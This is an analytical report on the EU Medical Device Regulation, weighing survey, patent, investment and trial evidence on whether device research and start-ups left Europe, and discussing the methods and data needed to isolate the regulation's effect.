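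Inconsistency between notified bodies is harder to attribute to either the rules or the way they were introduced. The reform was supposed to reduce it, but more companies said it had grown than said it had shrunk. Some of it may fade as assessors gain experience. But the EU still relies on dozens of separate certifiers, supervised by different national authorities, so some inconsistency is built into the system, as it was under the directives.

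The European Commission reached a similar view in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It called the extensions a short-term solution that could not fix the structural problems. It also conceded that several requirements were disproportionate to the devices' risks, so it no longer blamed the transition alone.

### The reform proposed in December 2025

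The proposal would keep private notified bodies and the CE mark. Some of its measures would improve procedures, while others would reduce the checks that certain devices must pass. According to Trevino, it would relax classification, end recertification at fixed intervals, create special routes for breakthrough devices, and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable.

| Proposed change | Likely effect on the standard of proof |
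|---|---|
| Lower risk classes for certain devices | Lowers it for those devices, because a lower class brings less outside checking |
| No fixed five-year recertification | Leaves the first certificate as demanding as before but removes a scheduled later check |
| Special routes for breakthrough devices | Lowers it before sale if companies may supply some of the evidence afterwards |
| Predictable timelines for notified bodies | None |
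| Commission and foreign experts help to monitor notified bodies | None for devices, though supervision could become stricter |
| Broader role for expert panels, and help from the European Medicines Agency in coordinating national authorities | None |

Predictable timelines would make it easier for the Lyon company to plan the European launch of its new hernia mesh and reassure investors. No longer having to renew every five years would save it money later. But the company would still need to run its trial unless the reform also changed the mesh's class or the evidence required for it.

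Ending fixed recertification is the hardest change to classify. A full review every five years can catch products whose evidence has become outdated, but it also takes up assessors' time on products that have caused no trouble. Under the proposal, notified bodies would prioritize products by risk. Their trade group has asked for access to Eudamed to do this, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. The request is reasonable because, without incident data, notified bodies will struggle to tell which products need attention.

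Support for the reform extends beyond industry. Nine governments, including those of France and Germany, called for changes in November 2024. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions, provided that it protects patient safety. The industry group MedTech Europe broadly supports the changes for diagnostic tests but wants some of them to go further, according to another edition of RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Pharma Deutschland, a trade association, welcomed many of the improvements that the European Parliament's health committee had drafted by July (*Medizinprodukte-Verordnung*, 2026).

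The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, has made the clearest criticism. It warned in December 2026 that fewer independent checks, together with exemptions from the EU's AI Act, could create new risks for patients. Several of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from those checks, so it has expertise but also a commercial interest in keeping them, while manufacturers have an interest in reducing them.

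Parliament had argued about recertification before the Commission made its proposal. In October 2024 it passed a resolution calling for the rules to be revised. The centre-left S&D Group said it had fought off calls from the centre-right European People's Party to abolish recertification without proper assessment. Changeur's *European Parliament calls for a rapid review of rules on medical devices* reports that Parliament also rejected, by 317 votes to 277, a People's Party amendment that would have demanded a revision by the end of September 2025. Most of that dispute was about speed and safeguards, since the resolution accepted that the law needed revision.

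On 3 December 2026 the health committee approved the Commission's proposal with some changes, RAPS reported. The full Parliament is due to vote this month and must then agree on a final text with the Council, which represents national governments. Until they agree, a manufacturer deciding whether to certify an old implant before the end of 2027 has to budget for a renewal five years later that the new law may abolish.

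## Did start-ups and research move out of Europe?

Some manufacturers have moved research out of the EU in recent years, but most survey respondents have kept theirs there, and far more report dropping projects than moving them. Nobody seems to have counted the device companies that relocated. Studies of start-ups in general find that a small share move their headquarters abroad, mainly to reach investors and customers, and that nearly all that move keep some operations at home.

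### What moves when a company relocates

Suppose an American venture capital fund offers to invest in the Lyon company with the new hernia mesh, but only through an American corporation. The founders set up a parent company in Delaware, and the shareholders exchange their French shares for shares in the parent. Founders call this a flip. The laboratory, the engineers and the application for a CE mark stay in Lyon, and the company may use the new money to hire more people there.

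A list of headquarters would show that this company has left France, even though its payroll has not changed. The reverse also happens. Veugelers and Amaral-Garcia (2024), in *Financing EU Health Innovation*, give the example of the device maker Medtronic, which has its headquarters in Ireland but does most of its work, including research, in the United States.

Launch plans are even weaker evidence of where a company is based. Johnson and colleagues report that 89 per cent of companies would seek American approval first, but they could do so without moving anyone. One chief executive who told them that "MDR is killing innovation" was still running a heart device company based in Europe.

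### What German manufacturers reported

The most detailed figures on research come from BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH's *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025). These four German industry organisations ran an online survey in the summer of 2025 and used answers from 245 manufacturers, 209 of them headquartered in Germany. Nearly two thirds had fewer than 250 employees. The organisations state openly that they wanted evidence to support a revision of the two laws.

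Of the companies that responded, 53 per cent said the MDR or IVDR had led them to reduce their research and development projects over the previous five years. The share was 70 per cent among makers of diagnostic tests. Of the companies that had cut projects, 46 per cent, or roughly a quarter of all respondents, reported a fall of more than three quarters.

Only 20 per cent of companies had cut research staff, so research teams do not appear to have shrunk as much as the number of projects. A small company that drops its only project loses 100 per cent of its projects but may not dismiss anyone. Companies also said they had moved people and money from research to regulatory paperwork, so some engineers probably kept their jobs but worked on technical files instead. MedTech Europe's 2024 survey found a similar mismatch between new projects and research budgets.

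Almost 70 per cent of the companies surveyed had kept their research in the EU over the previous five years. Almost 15 per cent had moved part of it outside the EU, and almost 4 per cent (fewer than ten companies) had moved all of it. About 2 per cent had moved research into the EU.

Departures therefore outnumbered arrivals by about nine to one, but a survey of mostly German companies was bound to find more departures. It would seldom have reached an American manufacturer that had opened a laboratory in Munich. However, it probably also missed German companies that had left altogether. The published results don't show where the research went, and because Switzerland and Britain are both non-EU countries, opening a laboratory in Zurich counts the same as moving to Boston. The results link the cuts in projects to the new laws, but not these moves.

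The survey's findings on new products are easy to misquote because the report words them in two ways. According to the detailed results, 40 per cent of manufacturers no longer launch innovations in the EU because of the new laws, and more than half of these companies launch them in other markets instead, most often the United States. According to the summary, more than 40 per cent "have not launched innovative products in the EU", and "more than half" refers to the innovations that went elsewhere rather than to the companies. A company that sells one of its five new products abroad would count differently under each wording. Neither version makes clear whether a company held back one product or all of them.

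In the detailed version, a little over a fifth of respondents took innovations to other markets, and a little under a fifth withheld them from Europe without launching them elsewhere. Shelving a product deprives patients everywhere of it, including Americans who would have gained from a US launch.

The responses on orphan devices also suggest that companies often give up products without relocating. Of the 22 respondents that had ever sold an orphan device, 14 had discontinued orphan products because of the new laws. That proportion is worrying, although the sample is small. The Austrian institute's surveys could not provide this figure.

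Factories may be more likely to leave than laboratories. Of the companies with production in the EU, 34 per cent planned to move some or all of it out, and 62 per cent to keep it there. These were only plans. The companies blamed the MDR, but also energy prices, wages, sick leave, a shortage of skilled workers and other EU laws, such as restrictions on certain chemicals. Moving a factory doesn't exempt a company from the MDR, but complying with it can use up money that might have kept an expensive German factory open.

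### A survey of digital health companies

Software companies have no factories to move, so they might be expected to leave Europe first. For *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, Svempe (2026) emailed 691 medical software manufacturers listed in the Eudamed database in April 2025. Only 35 answered, and 31 of those were small or medium-sized.

Six of the 35 had cancelled the launch of a new product because of the MDR, and eight had discontinued at least one existing product. Ten were planning or considering a shutdown because of the regulatory burden. Six had withdrawn or were withdrawing at least one product from the EU market while still selling it elsewhere.

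Those last six matter for relocation, but their answers don't show that they moved. Svempe describes them as "exiting the EU market" and argues that companies are moving their businesses abroad, along with jobs and tax revenues. However, the question was about sales of at least one product. A company in Helsinki could answer yes after withdrawing one of its apps from Europe, even if all its programmers stayed in Finland and its other apps stayed on sale.

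The sample of 35 companies is also very small. The true share leaving the market for at least one product could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 34 per cent, even if the sample had been random. It was not random, because about 95 per cent of the companies Svempe contacted did not reply, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply.

The ten start-ups that were considering closure may be the more serious finding, because a start-up that moves to Boston can still finish its product, while the product of one that closes probably reaches nobody. But "considering" could mean anything from a passing thought to a serious plan, and many young software companies fail for reasons unrelated to regulation.

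A company can also avoid MDR certification without leaving Europe by selling its app as a wellness product and making no medical claims for it. Of the 35 companies surveyed, 16 thought a CE mark was not worth getting when selling to individual consumers, and eight thought it was. Most thought it worthwhile when selling to doctors, hospitals or insurers. Svempe suspects that many developers of low-risk tools choose the wellness market deliberately. Europe would then keep the company and its jobs but lose some of the evidence that the product works. The survey went only to manufacturers of medical software, so it can't show how many developers have made this choice.

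### What company accounts suggest

Company accounts are a useful check on survey answers because last year's revenue is harder for a manager to exaggerate. In *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, Maresova, Rezny and colleagues (2021) collected the revenues, profits and registered devices of 50 Czech manufacturers, then estimated how much more each would pay for certification under the MDR.

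To do this, they multiplied the number of devices a company had in each risk class by the expected rise in cost for that class. An expert expected no rise for class I and a rise of about 2.5 times current costs for the other classes. The researchers reduced the figure for companies with more than one device in a class, because manufacturers often certify several devices together. They then divided the result by the company's revenue.

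| Employees | Companies | Average profit (% of revenue) | Expected rise in certification costs (% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4 | −169 | 10.1 |
| 6–9 | 7 | −16 | 5.3 |
| 10–19 | 5 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 20–24 | 4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 25–49 | 9 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 50–99 | 6 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| 100–199 | 8 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 200–249 | 2 | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| 250–499 | 3 | 14.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000–1,999 | 2 | 10.5 and 11.3 | Less than 0.1 |

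The smallest companies face by far the largest burden relative to their size, but only one group, the five companies with 10 to 19 employees, would go from profit to loss because of it. Companies with fewer than ten employees were already losing money on average, either because they were failing or because they were young and funded by investors. Larger companies would lose part of their profit, and the largest would lose very little. However, the large companies in Svempe's survey also reported that the MDR had added significantly or severely to their costs. They make different products and may have included costs other than certificates, but the difference is a reason to ask companies for cost figures as well as opinions.

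The Czech figures are forecasts that Maresova and colleagues published in April 2021, a month before the MDR applied. They combine actual profits with an expert's estimate of the extra costs. The figures leave out new clinical trials, which could cost a small company far more than its certificates.

The researchers looked more closely at one company, Mediatrade, which makes external pacemakers and was selling about 48 a year. They forecast a small profit for 2020 to 2022 under the old rules and a significant loss under the MDR. Exporting more would reduce the loss only somewhat, because the company would have to spend more on marketing. Raising prices by 15 per cent would reduce the loss to €2,444 over the three years. But such an increase might be difficult, because Mediatrade aimed to charge no more than 40,000 Czech crowns, the most a hospital could spend on a pacemaker without a formal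 tender.

Moving abroad would not have helped Mediatrade much, because its customers were Czech hospitals. The researchers thought some small manufacturers might switch to non-medical products instead.

### Patents, sales, jobs and trials

Broader statistics do not show start-ups and research leaving Europe in large numbers, though most would be slow to reflect such a move. The European Commission reports that medical device patents granted rose by 29.5 per cent between 2017 and 2024, and applications by 19 per cent. The EU is still the second-largest source of such patents, after the United States.

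Patent offices usually take years to examine an application, so many of the patents granted in 2024 must protect inventions from before the MDR applied. Applications are a more current measure, and they grew by an average of about 2.5 per cent a year. But the figures compare only two years, so applications could have risen until 2021 and fallen since. The figures may also cover everyone who seeks protection in Europe, not only European inventors, in which case American and Chinese companies could account for some of the growth.

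A patent also gives no sign of where the product goes on sale, and may protect one that never reaches European hospitals.

In the German survey, 22 per cent of companies reported filing fewer patent applications since the new laws and only 4 per cent reported filing more. This needn't contradict the Commission's figures, because a few large companies can file enough to offset a decline among many small ones. Respondents said that getting from an idea to a finished product often takes five to eight years. A patent lasts 20 years, so a company that files at the start may have only about 12 years of protected sales. Several companies wanted an extension like the one available for drugs. BVMed and its partners give no figure for how long development took under the directives, so it is not known how much of that time is due to the MDR.

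Sales have also held up. The European market for devices grew by an average of 6 per cent a year over the past decade, and the market for diagnostic tests by 4.3 per cent. These figures measure what Europeans buy, so they include an American catheter sold to a hospital in Munich and a price rise on a product from the 1990s. The Commission thinks the growth likely reflects wider expansion and rising demand, and doesn't treat it as evidence of innovation.

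Europe also exported €5 billion more in devices than it imported in 2024. Exports come mostly from existing factories and established products, so a trade surplus could persist for years after companies had stopped developing new ones in Europe. Employment, at more than 930,000, is also a weak measure of research, because a company that replaces five design engineers with five people who write clinical reports has the same headcount. The employment total is for a single year, so it can't show a trend, and it includes Britain, Norway and Switzerland, where a company may have moved to leave the EU.

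Clinical investigations are the best of these measures, because they reflect current research and the MDR regulates those that companies run in the EU. According to a survey of national authorities, applications to run them have stayed steady, and authorities have continued to approve about 85 per cent. Investigations for research purposes and studies of products already on sale have both increased. The Commission concludes that companies still do research in Europe before they launch products.

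That seems right, but the MDR requires trials for many devices that did not previously need them. If companies were developing as many devices as before and testing them in Europe, applications would probably rise. A steady number of applications could mean that companies are developing fewer devices, running more trials abroad, or still using extensions to put off the work. The total also gives a trial in a thousand patients the same weight as a first test in five patients.

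Some early trials may have begun moving to the United States before the MDR applied. Brosky's report for BioWorld quotes Semih Oktay, a consultant who used to review heart devices for the FDA, as saying in 2017 that he "never would have imagined going for a first-in-human in the U.S." A first-in-human is the first trial of a device in patients, and American companies used to run these trials abroad. By 2017 the FDA had been trying for several years to attract them, so both American and European reforms may explain the change.

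### Why start-ups move to the United States

Researchers have studied relocation mainly among start-ups backed by venture capital, in all industries. The economists Stefan Weik, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun followed 11,000 of them from 17 European countries. About 6 per cent moved to another country, most of them to the United States, according to *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*, a summary from the economists' research centre, CEFS in Munich. The companies that moved accounted for 17 per cent of the value that all the start-ups created, so on average they were worth about three times as much as those that stayed. Some of that difference may have arisen after the move, when the companies had access to American money.

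Other estimates are lower. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the relocation rate at 3.3 to 4.3 per cent. It covered almost 17,000 start-ups with venture capital, according to Science|Business' *In some cases, partial relocation is unavoidable and may bring benefits*. *The new argonauts* gives a rate of 1.4 per cent for companies with venture capital, using records collected over 20 years. Its sample includes companies outside Europe, which probably explains part of the gap. The rates also depend on what each team counted as a move and how long it followed each company.

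Domnick and colleagues also examined comparable start-ups without venture capital, of which only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent relocated. Companies with venture capital were roughly ten times as likely to move. Both groups face the same European rules, so regulation alone can't explain the difference. Investors might explain it, since they may ask companies to move and they also choose ambitious companies that might have moved anyway.

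Relocation rates also vary widely between countries. In Romania, 14.9 per cent of start-ups with venture capital relocated, compared with 1.9 per cent in Italy and Spain. EU law is largely the same in all three, which again suggests that local conditions, such as the supply of capital, explain the difference. EU rules could still be raising the rate everywhere, but comparing member states would not show this.

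Weik and his co-authors found that money from foreign investors, particularly American ones, strongly predicted a move. *The new argonauts* likewise finds that companies went to places with more investors, and that their existing investors and those investors' connections best predicted where they went.

The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on interviews with 71 of the 440 companies contacted by the consultancy EY. Nearly all of the 71 had moved their headquarters or other functions out of the EU, or had been started abroad by European founders. Of these, 55 had gone to the United States and 13 to Britain. Their main reasons were access to markets and funding, but regulation and the supply of experienced sales staff also mattered. In 11 cases investors had explicitly asked the company to relocate, and other founders had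 moved because they expected such a request.

All 71 companies had kept their technical staff and research in the EU, where they found skilled and cheaper engineers. Many had done a flip like the Lyon company's, and for some the American entity was little more than a shell. Domnick and colleagues similarly found that 97 per cent of the venture-backed companies that relocated kept some operations at home, and that about a quarter of their chief executives did not move.

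A company that keeps "some operations" in its home country may keep very little there. Weik, Achleitner and Braun found that most of a relocated company's workforce ended up in the new country. Both findings can be true of a company that keeps 20 engineers in Lyon and hires 60 people in Boston. Whether France has lost anything depends on whether the company would otherwise have hired those 60 people in Lyon, or run out of money and hired nobody.

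None of these studies gives a separate rate for device companies. Science|Business reports that life-science start-ups move more often than manufacturers, probably because expensive equipment is hard to move. Device makers resemble both. Start-ups also tend to move when they are very young, often before a device company would apply for a CE mark. If the MDR drives such companies abroad, it must do so largely through what founders and investors expect.

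An effect like this would be hard to detect. Suppose Europe has 1,000 device start-ups with venture capital, that 4 per cent of them normally relocate, and that the MDR raises the rate to 6 per cent. Twenty more companies would move their headquarters, and perhaps one more would leave without keeping any operations at home. A survey of 100 of them would on average find six that had moved instead of four, which could easily happen by chance. But if the 20 included the most promising companies, as the figures on value suggest they might, the loss could matter a good deal.

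### Money for health start-ups

Venture capital for European health companies did not collapse immediately after the EU adopted the MDR in 2017. Veugelers and Amaral-Garcia compared the number of deals in Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, with the number in the United States. Europe had 36.5 per cent as many deals as the United States in 2013 and 75 per cent as many in 2018, but the figure fell back to 60 per cent by 2021.

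The fall could reflect investors' worries as the MDR approached, but the figures cover all health companies. Almost half of the European deals were in biotechnology, which develops mainly drugs. In medical equipment, Europe had nearly caught up with the United States in deals per year. The data also end in 2021, the year the MDR began to apply, so they don't cover later investment.

Europe's weakness is in late-stage deals, which pay for a company's growth once it has a working product. Europe had a quarter as many of these deals as the United States, and the average deal was somewhat less than half the size, so European companies raised roughly an eighth as much late-stage money, or slightly less.

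If the MDR caused companies to relocate, it most plausibly did so through this shortage of capital. Under a stricter standard of clinical evidence, a company needs more money for trials before it can sell anything in Europe. If European funds can't supply it, the company turns to American ones, which may want an American parent company and an American launch. No study seems to have tested this explanation, and the shortage is much older than the MDR.

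Foreign investment can also move research out of Europe without any formal relocation. *The scale-up finance gap in the EU* notes that foreign investors now dominate large, late-stage investments in European companies, which makes foreign takeovers likely. A new owner may then close a research department that duplicates one of its own, and this loss would not appear in a count of start-ups that moved their headquarters.

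### Device companies that explained their choices

No published count of device companies that left Europe is known, and no company is known to have publicly blamed the MDR for moving its head office or laboratory. Such companies may well exist, because small private firms can move without attracting much attention. The European Investment Bank found no reliable way to track start-up moves in any industry, and company databases often listed the wrong country of origin.

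The companies that appear in press reports mostly changed where they launched. Medtronic, for example, launched its Evolut Pro heart valve first in the United States, where the FDA approved it in March 2017 while the company was still waiting for the CE mark. Rhonda Robb, the manager responsible, told BioWorld that European requirements varied by country, whereas the United States had a single set. Her complaint was about Europe before the MDR applied, and she did not mention moving any research.

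Companies also say they consider moving for reasons that have little to do with device law. Deloitte's *Europe's MedTech Attractiveness* (2024) reports that a shortage of skilled workers, particularly in digital technology and data, could push manufacturers to relocate or invest more in other regions.

Counts of relocations also miss founders who choose another country from the start. If a French engineer sets up her first company in Boston, France may lose as much as if she had moved an existing company there, but she isn't counted. The European Investment Bank interviewed some of these founders and found that their companies, like those that had moved, often ended up with their commercial side abroad and their engineers in Europe.

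Device regulation has also influenced this choice in Europe's favour. Middle Peak Medical, which was developing a treatment for heart valve disease, set up operations in Munich in 2013. Medical Plastics News' *Device manufacturers fear EU overhaul will affect business* reports that Regina Hodits, whose firm led the company's European investors, argued that the United States had "cut itself off from certain paths of innovation" by requiring new devices to be better than existing ones. If Europe's easier rules helped to bring such companies to Munich, the MDR may have kept some later start-ups from beginning in Europe, and a list of companies that left would not include them.

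## Can the effect of the regulation be separated from everything else?

Researchers have not yet separated the MDR's effect from other influences. The most promising way to do so would be to compare device types that the MDR moved into a higher risk class with similar types whose class it left unchanged, but nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest rigorous evidence comes from the United States, where patents and new products increased sharply after the FDA relaxed its requirements for certain devices. This makes it more plausible that strict rules reduce innovation, but it does little to show whether innovation moves to another country.

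### Other reasons to favour the United States

The American market was already the largest in the world when companies launched in Europe first, so its size alone cannot explain a recent shift to launching in the United States first. But it may matter in combination with the MDR. Suppose a company expects to earn twice as much per year in the United States as in Europe, but can start selling in Europe three years sooner, so it launches in Europe first. If the MDR removes the three-year lead, the company launches in the United States first instead. It would not have switched without the MDR, and it would have had little reason to switch if the two markets had been the same size. Higher American prices would have the same effect as a larger market. In a case like this, nobody can say what percentage of the change each cause produced.

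Slow reimbursement and a shortage of late-stage venture capital also predate the MDR and may matter more now that a company needs larger trials before it can sell in Europe. Experts now also assess some high-risk devices at EU level to see whether they are clinically better than existing treatments, and national health systems can use the results when deciding what to pay for. The European Commission chose the first two devices, both replacement heart valves, in October 2026, according to Azamatov and colleagues. These assessments came too late to explain what companies said in 2022 or 2024, but future studies of the MDR's effect will have to allow for them.

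The FDA's reforms are a stronger rival explanation because they came at about the right time. High-risk devices had begun to launch first in the United States more often before the MDR applied. This suggests that the MDR was not the only cause, although companies could have started planning for it in 2017. In 2010, American companies much preferred European regulation to the FDA's, while 67 per cent of the German companies in a more recent survey rated the EU system below the FDA's, according to Citeline's *Germany*. Those answers could reflect a better FDA, a worse European system or both.

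Brexit is a weaker explanation. Britain left the single market at the end of 2020, five months before the MDR applied. Azamatov and colleagues report that many device companies had to duplicate paperwork or move some manufacturing into the EU to keep their market access. That brought some manufacturing into the EU and gave companies already there little reason to prefer the United States.

The pandemic probably reduced innovation in the same years. A study of more than 2,400 German firms in all industries found that those hit hard by the pandemic cut their innovation activity by about 18 per cent on average, and that the cuts lasted (ZEW's *The German Innovation System Is Suffering from Long COVID*). Device makers may have fared differently, because some lost sales when hospitals postponed operations while others had more orders than they could fill. The pandemic could therefore explain part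 of a fall in new devices. It is a weaker explanation for a shift from Europe to the United States, because it hit both.

### Comparing devices that changed class with devices that did not

The MDR moved artificial spinal discs from class IIb to class III but left spinal screws and plates in class IIb. Makers of all these products sell to similar hospitals, deal with the same FDA and went through the same pandemic. If new discs became scarcer in Europe while new screws and plates did not, the move to class III would be a likely reason.

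Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They measure how much each group changed, then subtract the unaffected group's change from the affected group's. The figures in this table are invented.

| New devices launched in Europe per year (invented) | Before the MDR | After the MDR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types moved to a higher class | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Similar types left in the same class | 100 | 80 | −20 |
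| Difference between the two changes | | | −20 |

The first row shows a loss of 40 devices a year, but the second suggests that 20 of them would have disappeared anyway. The estimated effect of the MDR's higher class is therefore a loss of 20 devices a year. That estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends in the years before 2017.

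Azamatov and colleagues found that the parts of the European market with the heaviest evidence requirements are growing most slowly, while digital health and wearable devices, which are mostly in lower risk classes, are growing fastest. But digital health might be growing faster because it is newer, so this comparison proves little about regulation without data from before the stricter regulation.

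Even a well-run test would measure only the extra effect of moving to a higher class, because the MDR also tightened the rules for devices that stayed in the same class. If the MDR caused half of the fall among those devices in the example, its full effect on the devices that moved up would be 30 devices a year, not 20.

To find out whether companies had stopped developing the missing devices or were selling them elsewhere, the researcher would have to repeat the calculation with worldwide launches. The lack of matched European and American launch dates is most limiting here.

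### What could distort the result

The EU did not choose at random which devices to move to a higher class. Surgical mesh went into class III after patients had suffered serious harm, and surgeons had good reason to use less of it whatever its class. A test based on mesh might therefore attribute to the MDR a decline caused by the safety scandal. Software poses a different problem because most medical software moved to a higher class, as Svempe (2024) points out in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, so little remains in its old class for comparison.

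Companies can also move resources between the two groups. If a manufacturer transfers its engineers from discs to plates, the number of new discs falls and the number of new plates rises, so the test overstates the total loss.

The timing of the reform would also distort the estimate. A company that hurried to certify a disc under the directives in 2020 would add one device to the earlier period and remove one from the later period, which would exaggerate any harm from the regulation. The extended deadlines have the opposite effect because they let companies put off certifying their older products. That work is greatest for products moved to a higher class, and delaying it gave engineers more time for new devices than they will have as the deadlines approach. The next table shows how the estimate would change if each of these effects involved ten devices a year.

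| Invented case | Higher class, before and after | Same class, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 100, then 60 | 100, then 80 | −20 |
| Companies bring ten launches a year forward | 110, then 50 | 100, then 80 | −40 |
| Extended deadlines postpone ten losses a year | 100, then 70 | 100, then 80 | −10 |
| Both | 110, then 60 | 100, then 80 | −30 |

The true effect is the same in every row, but the estimates range from 10 to 40 devices a year. The extensions would distort a count of withdrawals even more directly, because many legacy devices are still on sale.

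A researcher could leave out the years just before and after 2021 and wait until the transition has ended. But the further apart the two periods are, the more time the groups have to diverge for unrelated reasons.

### Britain and Switzerland

Comparing Britain with the EU would not isolate the effect of the MDR, even though Britain kept rules based on the old directives when the EU switched (except in Northern Ireland, where the MDR applies). British hospitals can still buy devices with a CE mark, and British manufacturers must meet the MDR to sell in the EU. Companies often develop a device for Europe as a whole, so the MDR could have caused any fall in the number of new devices reaching British hospitals after 2021. British companies also had to adapt to Brexit in the same months, so their results would combine the full effect of Brexit with part of the effect of the MDR.

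Switzerland cannot serve as a comparison country without the MDR either, because it adopted equivalent rules on the same dates. The EU also declined to update the mutual recognition agreement under which the two sides had accepted each other's device certificates, so Switzerland lost that agreement. Comparing Switzerland with the EU would at best isolate the effect of this new trade barrier.

Eichler, Apreda and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two changes in a study for the Swiss government, *Vertiefungsstudie MRA Fallbeispiel Medizinprodukte*, by interviewing 14 manufacturers and 12 distributors in person. They estimated that the end of mutual recognition cost manufacturers as a whole a one-off 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of their EU sales, and then 0.10 to 0.14 per cent a year. Small companies paid far more relative to their sales. The one-off cost was 2.2 per cent for the median manufacturer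 and more than 9 per cent for a quarter of manufacturers.

About a third of the manufacturers had considered moving production or distribution into the EU, and two had done so, at least partly because the trade barrier had made that market harder to reach from outside. One of these moves eliminated several dozen Swiss jobs. Most manufacturers said the change had not affected where they invested, and all the small ones that considered moving decided against it. The sample is tiny, and the companies chose to take part.

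The Swiss case also gives a reason to distrust early forecasts. MedTech Dive reported that the Swiss industry association expected one-off costs of CHF 114 million and yearly costs of CHF 75 million. Eichler and colleagues later put manufacturers' one-off costs at CHF 31.5 million and their yearly costs at CHF 7.5 million. They suggest that companies had overestimated the damage, prepared for it or exaggerated it for strategic reasons, though both estimates come from small samples.

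On the import side, the Swiss market now has 1,200 fewer suppliers than it had under the agreement, according to Citeline's *Getting Back On The EU Agenda Is Uppermost For Swiss Medtech Industry*. The trade barrier may not explain the whole drop. Eichler and colleagues think the stricter device rules were probably a much more common cause of products leaving the market than the trade barrier was. However, the Swiss diagnostics association told them that about 5 per cent of tests had disappeared because of the barrier and another 5 per cent because of the stricter rules. This is one of the few attempts to quantify each cause, but it is only the association's own estimate.

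The Swiss device industry's revenue grew by 6 per cent a year between 2021 and 2023, twice as fast as the Swiss economy (kmu.admin.ch, *Swiss medtech industry continues to grow*, 2024). It might have grown faster without either change.

MedTech Europe (2026) reports that the EU and Switzerland have since signed a package updating the agreement. Once the update takes effect, the trade barrier will disappear while the strict device rules remain, so researchers will be able to isolate the barrier's effect.

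### When the FDA relaxed its requirements

In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers examined device types that the US FDA had moved into a lower class, the reverse of up-classification. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from class III to class II, which usually let manufacturers use the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. Others, such as ventilator tubing, went from class II to class I, where most products need no FDA review before sale.

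The FDA made these changes in different years, which creates a trap for researchers. Suppose it reclassified contact lenses in 1994 and another device in 2008. If contact lenses serve as the comparison for the second device, their patents may still be rising because of their own reclassification, and the effect on the second device will look too small. Rogers avoided this by building a separate dataset for each reclassified type, with suitable comparison types, and then stacking the datasets to estimate one average effect. In simplified form, the equation is:

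*Y* = usual level for the device type + change common to all types that year + *β* × *D* + error

*Y* is an outcome such as the number of patents, and *D* is 1 for a reclassified type after the change and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *β* is therefore the extra change in the reclassified types. Rogers calculated the usual levels and common changes separately within each dataset.

He used three comparison groups, since each has its own weakness. The first contained device types that had similar numbers of patents and products before the change, the second contained devices for similar conditions, and the third contained device types that the FDA reclassified only later. The results were broadly similar across the three, and the reclassified types had not been pulling ahead of the comparison groups in the decade before the change.

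| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140 to 337%, a range that also covers new products submitted to the FDA | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Firms entering for the first time | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of medical procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
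| Serious safety events | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61 to 71% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the top of the range for patents and products is 315 per cent.)

These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Before a move from class III to class II, a typical device type had eight patents and one FDA submission a year, and a completely new firm entered about once a decade. A 600 per cent increase means about seven new firms a decade. But the patents filed after the change received more citations and had a higher market value, so companies were not just filing more low-quality patents. The firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the most experienced.

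Rogers attributes the surprising fall in hospitalisations after the rules were relaxed mainly to the greater risk of lawsuits. Companies could often defend themselves in court by showing that their devices had passed FDA review, and they lost this defence when the devices moved to class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which had more to lose in court, and did not improve after a 2015 change that did not alter companies' legal liability. For moves from class III to class II, Rogers estimates that safety tended to improve only for device types more than about 30 years old.

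### What carries over to Europe

The study is good evidence that the cost of approval can affect how many devices companies develop, and that it affects small newcomers most. Reversing the 140 per cent rise in patenting would mean a 58 per cent fall, but the study doesn't show that patenting falls by that much when a regulator raises a device's class. The FDA moved down devices that looked relatively safe for their class, whereas the EU moved some up because they had harmed people. The legal steps also differ, since a European class IIb implant already needed a notified body's certificate. The safety results may apply to Europe least of all, because they depend on the threat of American lawsuits.

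The study also measures how much innovation there is, not where it happens. Inventors from any country can get American patents, so a rise in their number does not show that any laboratory moved. Submissions to the FDA jumped almost at once after a move to class II, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that part of the jump came from devices that were already on sale in the EU and could now enter the United States more cheaply. Those devices were not invented because of the change, so the gradual rise in patents is better evidence of new research.

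Ariel Stern, another economist, studied American approvals from 1977 to 2007. She found that the first company with a new kind of device waited about 34 per cent longer for approval than the next company with a similar one, according to Azamatov and colleagues. Svempe explains that one reason is that the FDA can write guidance after it has dealt with the first product, which helps later applicants.

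A similar delay probably affected many European companies in the MDR's first years, when notified bodies had few earlier decisions to follow. This part of the delay should shrink as notified bodies gain experience, but a company with a truly new device will still have to go first. It may wait for a competitor to do so instead, and if every company waits, the device arrives later everywhere. Stern's figure shows why that could happen, but not whether Europe would lose the device to the United States.

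### Research on the MDR itself

Azamatov and colleagues searched the literature and found only two European sources linking the rules to innovation: a survey that manufacturers chose to answer and an economic model. They found no study that observed what would have happened without the MDR, a comparison that the European Commission could not make either.

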